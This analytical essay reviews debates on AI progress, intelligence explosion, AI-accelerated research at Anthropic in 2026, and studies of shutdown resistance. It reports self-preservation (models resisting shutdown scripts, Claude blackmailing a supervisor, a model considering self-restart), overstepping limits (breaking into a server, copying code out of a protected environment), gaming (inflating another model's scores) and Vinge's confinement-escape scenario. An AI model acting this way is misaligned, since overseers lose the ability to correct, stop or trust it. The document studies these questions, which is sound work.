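Moravec made the opposite case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as sharpening, to a picture of a million points. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow, or 160,000 times after he allowed a factor of ten for shortcuts. He compared the problem to early flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design to get off the ground, but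 "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can improve the wings after some experience in the air. He argued that researchers with weak computers were spending their careers searching for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. With faster computers, they could try several crude methods, compare the results and improve the best.

McCarthy replied the same month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he doubted that the current ideas in AI would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also pointed out that a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, but takes longer. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 should be able to process a single picture fully in 160,000 seconds, less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if vision lacked only raw power, he ought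 to be able to demonstrate the solution on one still picture.

This is a good argument that AI lacked programs as well as computing power, but it does not refute the comparison with flight. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can test fewer than 200 ideas a year. On a computer a thousand times faster, each test takes under three minutes. A lack of power can therefore slow progress even when the main shortage is of ideas, because people find good programs largely by trying bad ones. McCarthy accepted part of this, and wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

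Neither man changed his mind much. McCarthy (1987) said that human-level programs might take 5 to 500 years, because AI had conceptual problems that nobody had formulated. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still believed that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough for such programs. When a program needed a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, he took it as a sign that its designers did not understand the task.

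Moravec later conceded that computing power and understanding can partly replace each other. His estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes efficient programs that each do the work of a whole group of neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he wrote that simulating every neuron might take far more computing, but would spare programmers from working out what each group does. A more abstract program might need much less, perhaps little enough to run on existing computers, as McCarthy believed, but finding it might be "superhumanly difficult".

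Moravec's main evidence was historical. He calculated that from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), while computers became 100,000 times more powerful. AI laboratories had started with some of the largest computers of their day, then bought cheaper ones as funding tightened. After 1990 the speed of AI programs rose quickly, to 500 MIPS by 1998, and they began to read text and recognise speech. In October 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time. Chess programs, which had access to very powerful machines, had improved all along.

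The economist Robin Hanson replied that these examples were a biased sample. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because those problems needed so much computing. They worked on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where progress would not necessarily keep pace with computer speed. Hanson also asked why, if computing power determined the rate of progress, it would not make sense to fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on computers for the rest.

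Moravec worked out an example in reply. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. With the same budget, ten researchers could each have a supercomputer and would have enough power by year 14. But he did not believe the ten would succeed, because AI required a lot of trial and error and some luck, and ten people could not try enough things. His answer weakens the link between computing power and the date, because it means progress also depends on how many people are working on the problem and how many attempts they need, which his price chart does not measure.

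### Moravec's paradox

McCarthy worked mainly on logic, while Moravec was trying to get a robot across a room. For his doctorate he programmed the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that a large computer steered by remote control. The Cart planned a path, followed a little of it, then paused and planned again. He reported in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* that it took about five hours to complete a 20-metre course with three or four swerves around obstacles, and that it failed in some trials.

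Other programs of the period proved theorems and solved calculus problems on similar computers. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that these programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often did much worse than a six-month-old child. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do reasoning tasks that people find hard but have difficulty seeing and moving. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made similar observations in the 1980s.

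Moravec used evolution to explain why computers were better at arithmetic than at perception and movement. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do these things extremely well, and people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. Arithmetic is an extreme case. A person uses billions of neurons to handle roughly one digit a second, so a computer could beat people at it without being very powerful. In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times less capable in perception and movement.

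This is why Moravec used the retina to measure the brain. If he had used arithmetic, the computers of the 1950s would already have counted as superhuman. The paradox also led him to predict the order in which machines would catch up. He compared human abilities to a slowly flooding landscape. The water had covered arithmetic decades earlier and was now reaching chess and theorem proving. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the water to cover them within another half-century.

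The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the age of an ability is only a rough guide to how much computing it needs. Language also evolved recently, yet the computers of 1991 were very poor at it. Moravec could answer that understanding a sentence draws on much older abilities for dealing with objects and people. That may be true, but then it is hard to tell in advance which tasks count as old.

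### Four generations of robots

To develop the programs, Moravec planned to follow the order in which animal intelligence had evolved. Companies would sell simple robots first, and the income would pay for more capable ones. In 1991 he gave each generation of robots a decade. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave a level of computing power for each generation, but dates for only the first (2010) and the fourth (2040).

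| Generation | Dates (1991) | Computing power (1999) | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5 × 10⁹ ops | Lizard | Follows programs for simple chores |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 10¹¹ ops | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 × 10¹² ops | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 10¹⁴ ops | Human | Reasons and generalises |

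His 1991 paper illustrates the differences with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet as it chops, and keeps doing so until somebody moves it or changes the program. A second-generation robot has several options for each step, such as chopping with the other hand, and learns from its collisions by much the same rule as Warwick's robots at Reading. A third-generation robot practises in a simulated kitchen, so it learns to avoid the cabinet before it picks up a real knife. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program. Such programs cannot use raw camera images, but the simulation can supply them with simple facts, such as the knife's being on the countertop.

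Moravec thought that this route required no great theories, because evolution had built human intelligence in small steps that were each useful to the animal. Customers would play the role of natural selection. He was also fairly cautious about hardware. He allowed 30 years for the about 14 doublings needed to go from 5 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ ops, although computers were doubling in power every year when he wrote.

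But a computer with the power of a mouse's brain does not automatically have a mouse's abilities. Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, pointed to the Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and had produced little. He wrote that speed was necessary, but that the machine also needed the right structure. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. AI researchers had been trying to achieve it with computers a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. His reply is a strong argument that power is necessary, which Duch had already granted, but it does not show that power is enough. Moravec said his assumption would be proved wrong if people someday found particular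 human or animal skills that robots could not master even with enough computing power to match a whole brain.

The figure of 10¹⁴ ops also covers only running a finished mind. A robot's program would have to learn, as a child's brain does over years. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, and then copy the result into every machine they sold. On his figures, such a computer would run at 10¹⁷ ops and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. It would cost about $1 million by the time the robot's computer cost $1,000.

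Training a human-level program is affordable if it learns as efficiently as a child. If it needs 1,000 times as much experience, the same training takes 20 years or requires a $1 billion computer. Developers would also have to pay for all the designs that failed. Moravec estimated that natural intelligence evolved through no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and he assumed that engineers had already done much of the equivalent search. The $1,000 in his forecast does not include the cost of the rest. His date of about 2030 is when an ordinary buyer could afford to run a human-level program, provided that somebody had already found one.

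## Would machines that improve themselves leave people behind?

Moravec relied on engineers to find the programs for his robots, but I. J. Good thought machines would eventually do this work themselves. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it introduces the term "intelligence explosion". Good wanted the explosion to happen soon, provided people could control the machine.

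### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought this more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
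4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, so intelligence explodes and leaves people far behind.

Good's definition settles part of the question in advance, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything has already left people behind, even if it never designs another. It also describes a much more capable machine than Moravec's human-level robot. The fourth step adds a claim about how far ahead the machines would get and how quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

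His confidence is reasonable for the first redesign. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can probably improve on their work. Its successor has a harder job because it must improve on the work of a designer cleverer than any person. Each redesign starts from a better design, which is harder to improve on, and the four steps contain no reason to think that the designers will improve faster than the problem gets harder.

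Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described how the first such machine might come about. Good reasoned that if engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a baby's at many times the cost, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than any previous scientific progress, and it could later level off.

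Good also raised some of the best objections to his own argument. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, leaving computers very useful for finding information but uninspired at anything harder, though he thought this unlikely. In a note he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might take even an excellent artificial intelligence a very long time to solve.

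### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge (1993) turned Good's argument into a dated forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He acknowledged a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

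Vinge thought it could arrive by four routes:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, perhaps together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his dates mainly on the hardware trend, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, so the two men's forecasts are not independent evidence. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought thinking machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

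The third route, "intelligence amplification", makes Vinge's forecast hard to score because he did not say how capable a team of people and computers must be before it counts as greater than human. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He considered this route much easier than pure AI because it builds on minds that already work, and he proposed projects such as chess tournaments for human-computer teams.

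Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing people with other animals. Animals adapt largely through natural selection, in which changes are tested on living creatures. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that ran these simulations much faster would bring a similar jump. Vinge called this jump the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the world would no longer apply.

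In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online debate, one contributor replied that creatures far simpler than people can predict the human behaviour that matters to them well enough to survive. People might likewise be able to draw a few simple conclusions about their successors. Vinge himself predicted how a superhuman machine would respond to being locked up.

Vinge also described what people would see if no Singularity were coming. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that machines fell short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, computing performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of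 ever more complex hardware. This scenario depends on the levelling off, because computing that kept improving tenfold every five years, as Moravec forecast, would have closed even a ten-billion-fold gap in fifty years.

### Confinement and built-in rules

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither would work.

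Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the masters spend one minute on a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Wiener had worried that supervisors would get their information too late, and Vinge added that a prisoner could exploit the delay.

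The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on advice they do not fully understand. The second assumption is realistic if they built the machine for its advice. They could spend months checking each suggestion before using it, but they would then lose much of the benefit of a fast machine, while a less careful competitor would keep it.

A machine could also surpass people in the quality of its thinking, not just its speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years. He called a speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and expected the "strong" kind, a mind of better quality, to matter more in the long run. His imagined prisoner is superior only in speed, so a strongly superhuman machine should be even harder to hold.

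He objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He thought laws would fail for the same reason, since any country or company that obeyed them would let someone else get the machine first. This argument is most convincing in war, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. But in ordinary commerce, buyers often pay for restrictions. An airline, for example, prefers an autopilot that keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

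### When each generation's gain grows or shrinks

Suppose a machine has a design ability of 100, the same as the best human designers. It designs a successor with an ability of 110, which designs the next machine, and so on. The table shows three such series. In all three, better designers add more points, and the series differ only in how many more points a designer adds if its ability doubles.

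| Generation | Doubled ability adds 1.4 times as many points | Doubled ability adds twice as many points | Doubled ability adds four times as many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5th | 155 | 161 | 180 |
| 10th | 222 | 259 | 613 |
| 15th | 301 | 418 | 1.6 million |

In the left-hand series, every machine designs a better one, but the gain shrinks from 10 per cent in the first generation to 7 per cent in the tenth. The middle series grows by a steady 10 per cent per generation. In the right-hand series, the gain reaches 43 per cent by the tenth generation, and growth then becomes explosive. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if doubling a machine's ability more than doubles the number of points it adds to the next one.

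People who stayed at 100 would fall behind in all three series, but on the left they would have far more time to respond. If ability had a low ceiling, they would hardly fall behind. For example, if each generation added half as many points as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), ability would never reach 120.

The series are also hard to tell apart early on. After five generations the slowest is at 155 and the fastest at 180, so a test with a 10 per cent error in either direction could confuse them. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

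The table measures progress in generations, not years. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years, and even steady gains of 10 per cent would grow without limit in that time. But if every generation needed a new factory or a long training run, the same gains would take decades.

### The feedback loops in AI research

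Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this kind of reasoning to present-day AI. They measure the efficiency of AI methods by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Gains in efficiency can affect later gains in two ways. Old discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better methods produce more capable models, which help researchers find more methods.

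The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The loop through the models then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If old discoveries contribute another 0.3, the total is 0.7. If models later become twice as useful to researchers, the loop's strength rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.1.

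If the number of researchers and the supply of computing are held fixed, progress speeds up by itself only when the total is above 1. Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. The three series in the table have totals of 0.5, 1 and 2. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the contribution from discoveries that build on earlier ones has been well below 1, so companies have needed ever more research effort to keep up a steady pace. Whether AI progress runs away therefore depends on how much the models themselves contribute.

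That contribution can also run into a bottleneck. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the second process to a tenth of its computing, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If AI cuts it to a thousandth, the total is still just over 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress looks explosive until the unimproved process accounts for most of the computing.

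Experiments are another possible bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Even a machine with brilliant ideas would have to wait for experimental results. The economy can also create a feedback loop, since more capable models earn more money, which pays for more computing and data. This could speed up progress even if the models were mediocre researchers.

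Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare their condition with real data, measuring capability on an index of benchmark scores compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain had been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. Compounded over ten points, gains of 9 per cent make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15 per cent.

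They concluded that the loops were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be strengthening. They called the calculation rough and the uncertainty vast. The result depends heavily on the engineers' reports, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

No company claims to have Good's ultraintelligent machine, but AI systems already help build their successors, so a weaker form of the process he described can start before such a machine exists. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's research is done by AI.

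Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

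Anthropic produced these ratings itself, from internal messages and documents, and called the index a prototype. The figure also measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. If the 26 per cent took up 26 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly while everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, and human work would be the bottleneck. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck in programming at Anthropic.

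A more direct test came in November. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

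Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Four fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, somewhat short of a doubling. METR's wider estimate for the total speed-up, which allowed for doubts about the method, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

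Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 report put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thought that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

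In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company's progress had only about doubled, so most of the time they saved must have been lost elsewhere.

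METR cautions, according to Infobae, that the benchmark result may exaggerate the improvement because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for a similar possibility, that AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work that matters to the wider economy.

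METR's finding is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and it makes the 9 per cent estimate from September look less secure, but it does not establish a runaway. To meet Cunningham's condition, progress would have to keep speeding up even if computing and staff stopped growing, and METR compared two periods at an expanding company. A doubling of pace could be an early stage of the right-hand series in the table, or it could be temporary. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

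Bottlenecks will determine whether this is only a spurt. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he listed unexpected bottlenecks and mistaken estimates among the reasons it might not happen.

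Outsiders cannot settle the question by checking the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

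## Why would machines take control, and why not switch them off?

Faster AI research would let machines outthink people sooner, but it would not give the machines a reason to take control. Warwick offered four arguments that they would take control anyway, and Moravec shared two of them. An obvious objection to all four, which Warwick raised himself in his 1997 article, is that people can always switch a machine off.

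### Does intelligence bring dominance?

Warwick's best-known argument compares people with animals:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, since many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. Machines will therefore dominate people.

The first premise is true of humanity as a whole but not of every clever individual, and Warwick's article contains a counterexample. He imagined a newborn superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and wrote that other people could probably drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly. The superhuman would lose because it has no weapons, money or allies. A very intelligent machine that relied on people for electricity and spare parts would be in a similar position. The argument therefore holds only if the machines are numerous and well supplied as well as clever.

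The conclusion also requires more than ability, because intelligence does not include a desire to rule. People compete for status and territory because competing helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A chess program can beat every living person without having any aims beyond the game, and improving its play does not give it a desire for political power.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (in 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in 2012) gave what is now the standard answer to this objection. They argued that a machine does not need a wish to rule in order to take control, because some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to stay on, because it cannot deliver them while it is off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

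*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a formal version of the argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. If it leaves its off button alone, someone has a 50 per cent chance of pressing it, so the machine can expect 5 units. If it interferes with the button, the chance falls to 10 per cent and it can expect 9. A machine that cares only about these units will interfere. Thornley proved that, given six assumptions about how an agent chooses, any agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will do the same.

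One of his assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If the machine in the example counted tampering as a loss of 5 units, tampering would be worth only 4, and it would leave the button alone. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. He adds that a machine may have several goals. If one is human welfare, a catastrophe would badly set back that goal, so the machine would have a strong reason to accept being switched off before causing one.

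Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect a machine with a single goal to show some resistance to being switched off. It does not establish that a machine would resist when human survival is at stake, unless the machine gives people little or no weight. How much weight it gives them depends on which preferences it has and how it came to have them.

### Would machines that resist outlast the others?

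In *March of the Machines*, Warwick argued that machines could acquire a "will to survive" even if nobody gave them one:

1. Machines that modify themselves will change in different directions.
2. Some of these changes will make a machine more likely to resist being switched off.
3. Machines that resist will last longer than the others.
4. Over time, most of the machines still running will be ones that resist.

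Suppose a company runs 1,000 programs, 10 of which resist being switched off. Each month it tries to switch off a random tenth of them and replaces any that shut down with copies of those still running. The resisters always survive, so their number grows by 11 per cent a month relative to the rest, and they become the majority in less than four years. If the company also inspects its programs and deletes a fifth of the resisters every month, the resisters disappear twice as fast as the others and die out.

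The argument therefore works only if programs that resist control are harder to get rid of than ordinary ones. Usually they should be easier, because a company has good reason to delete a program that ignores its operators. But inspections that catch only the obvious cases would be dangerous, since they would favour programs whose resistance is hard to see.

The psychologist Peter J. Marshall has made a different objection, which Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite* summarises. Natural selection makes some traits more common over generations, but it does not give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive. Even if AI systems went through something similar, he argues, this would not tell us what staying switched on means to any one system. This is a fair point about motives, but it matters less for safety, because a program that blocks its own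 shutdown is a problem whether or not survival means anything to it.

The strongest reply to Warwick is that designers, not blind selection, choose a machine's goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) takes this view and concludes that developers can avoid dangerous behaviour by controlling an agent's goals and the actions open to it. But developers of current AI models control goals only indirectly. They repeatedly reward a model for finishing tasks and keep whatever changes make it succeed more often, which is also a form of selection. A model rewarded for persistence could learn to resist shutdown as one more obstacle to finishing its task, even if nobody rewarded it for resisting shutdown.

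### Testing models with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, tested this by giving thirteen models a list of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

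In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model did not know which instruction took priority, because the user had also asked it to finish the maths problems. The Straits Times article *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that in October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran a similar test on a DeepSeek model. The table shows the share of trials in which each model did not accept the shutdown.

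| Model | Warned of shutdown only | Also told to allow it | Told that allowing it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3 | 88–95% | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 2% | – |

The Gemini figures include every response except immediate compliance, even harmless ones such as looking at a file, so they cannot be compared directly with the others. The Google DeepMind team also produced the o3 result in the last column, using their own wording.

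Models that nearly always carried on after a bare warning nearly always stopped once they were told clearly enough that stopping mattered more than the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have triggered any survival drive it had. It complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. In many of the cases where it did not comply, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

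Palisade's researchers agree that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and they say they never claimed the models had a general wish to survive. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. In the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one critic objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction fixes one case, he argued, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. A member of the team replied that a goal supplied by the user is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because a standing instruction can override the user's goal.

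They disagree, in effect, about whether a general instruction works reliably in situations its author did not foresee. Grok 4 gives reason for doubt, since it resisted shutdown in 67 per cent of trials even after Palisade had clarified that it should allow the shutdown if this interrupted its work. Even a perfect score of zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million trials.

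### Blackmail, loyalty and ordinary office work

In Anthropic's best-known shutdown test, as Thorstad describes it, the company's Claude 4 model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models in such scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as only weakly positive, partly because a model could protect its goal only by causing harm. A model might have treated the scenario as a problem to solve.

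The role of the goal is also in dispute. In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that such behaviour almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the goal's importance (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). But Anthropic had found that most models still resorted to blackmail when given no explicit goal and told that their replacement had the same aims. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a preference for survival, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

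Kahn also describes an experiment in which seven models had to assess another model or manage its files, and had information that this work would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but all seven did so at significant rates, for example by inflating its scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why. Role-play, imitation of stories in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm or a real preference for preservation could each produce the result.

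Less dramatic tests find much less resistance. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the model had to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system stopped it. The model could ask for an extension or tamper with the controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

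In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether models comply with shutdown requests. They took recordings of programming and other computer work, inserted a request to stop at up to ten points in each, and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

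Failure rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of the command-line tests. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3 per cent of tests in any of the three settings. When models gave a reason, they often doubted the request or put the task first. One model, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

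Biyani and colleagues also found a trade-off between obeying real stop requests and resisting fake ones. Without a way to check who was asking, Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the stop requests in the command-line tests, but obeyed only one of 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 per cent of the requests from its user, but obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. An agent that obeys stop requests from anyone is easy to sabotage, so an off switch also needs a way to verify who is using it.

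These tests measure whether a model stops when asked. Refusing to stop is a weaker form of resistance than the forecasters had in mind, because an operator can still end the program or cut the power. Warwick's arguments require a machine that can prevent this, and none of the experiments gave a model a real chance to do so.

### Agents that acted without permission in 2026

Some evidence comes from outside laboratory tests. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October. A model working as a research assistant at OpenAI read in a chat that a system update would shut down its running copy. It considered setting up a job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI,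 said this did not yet count as misaligned behaviour, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. In the same disclosure, OpenAI said that one model had broken into an internal chip-design server during an evaluation and another had copied source code out of a protected environment.

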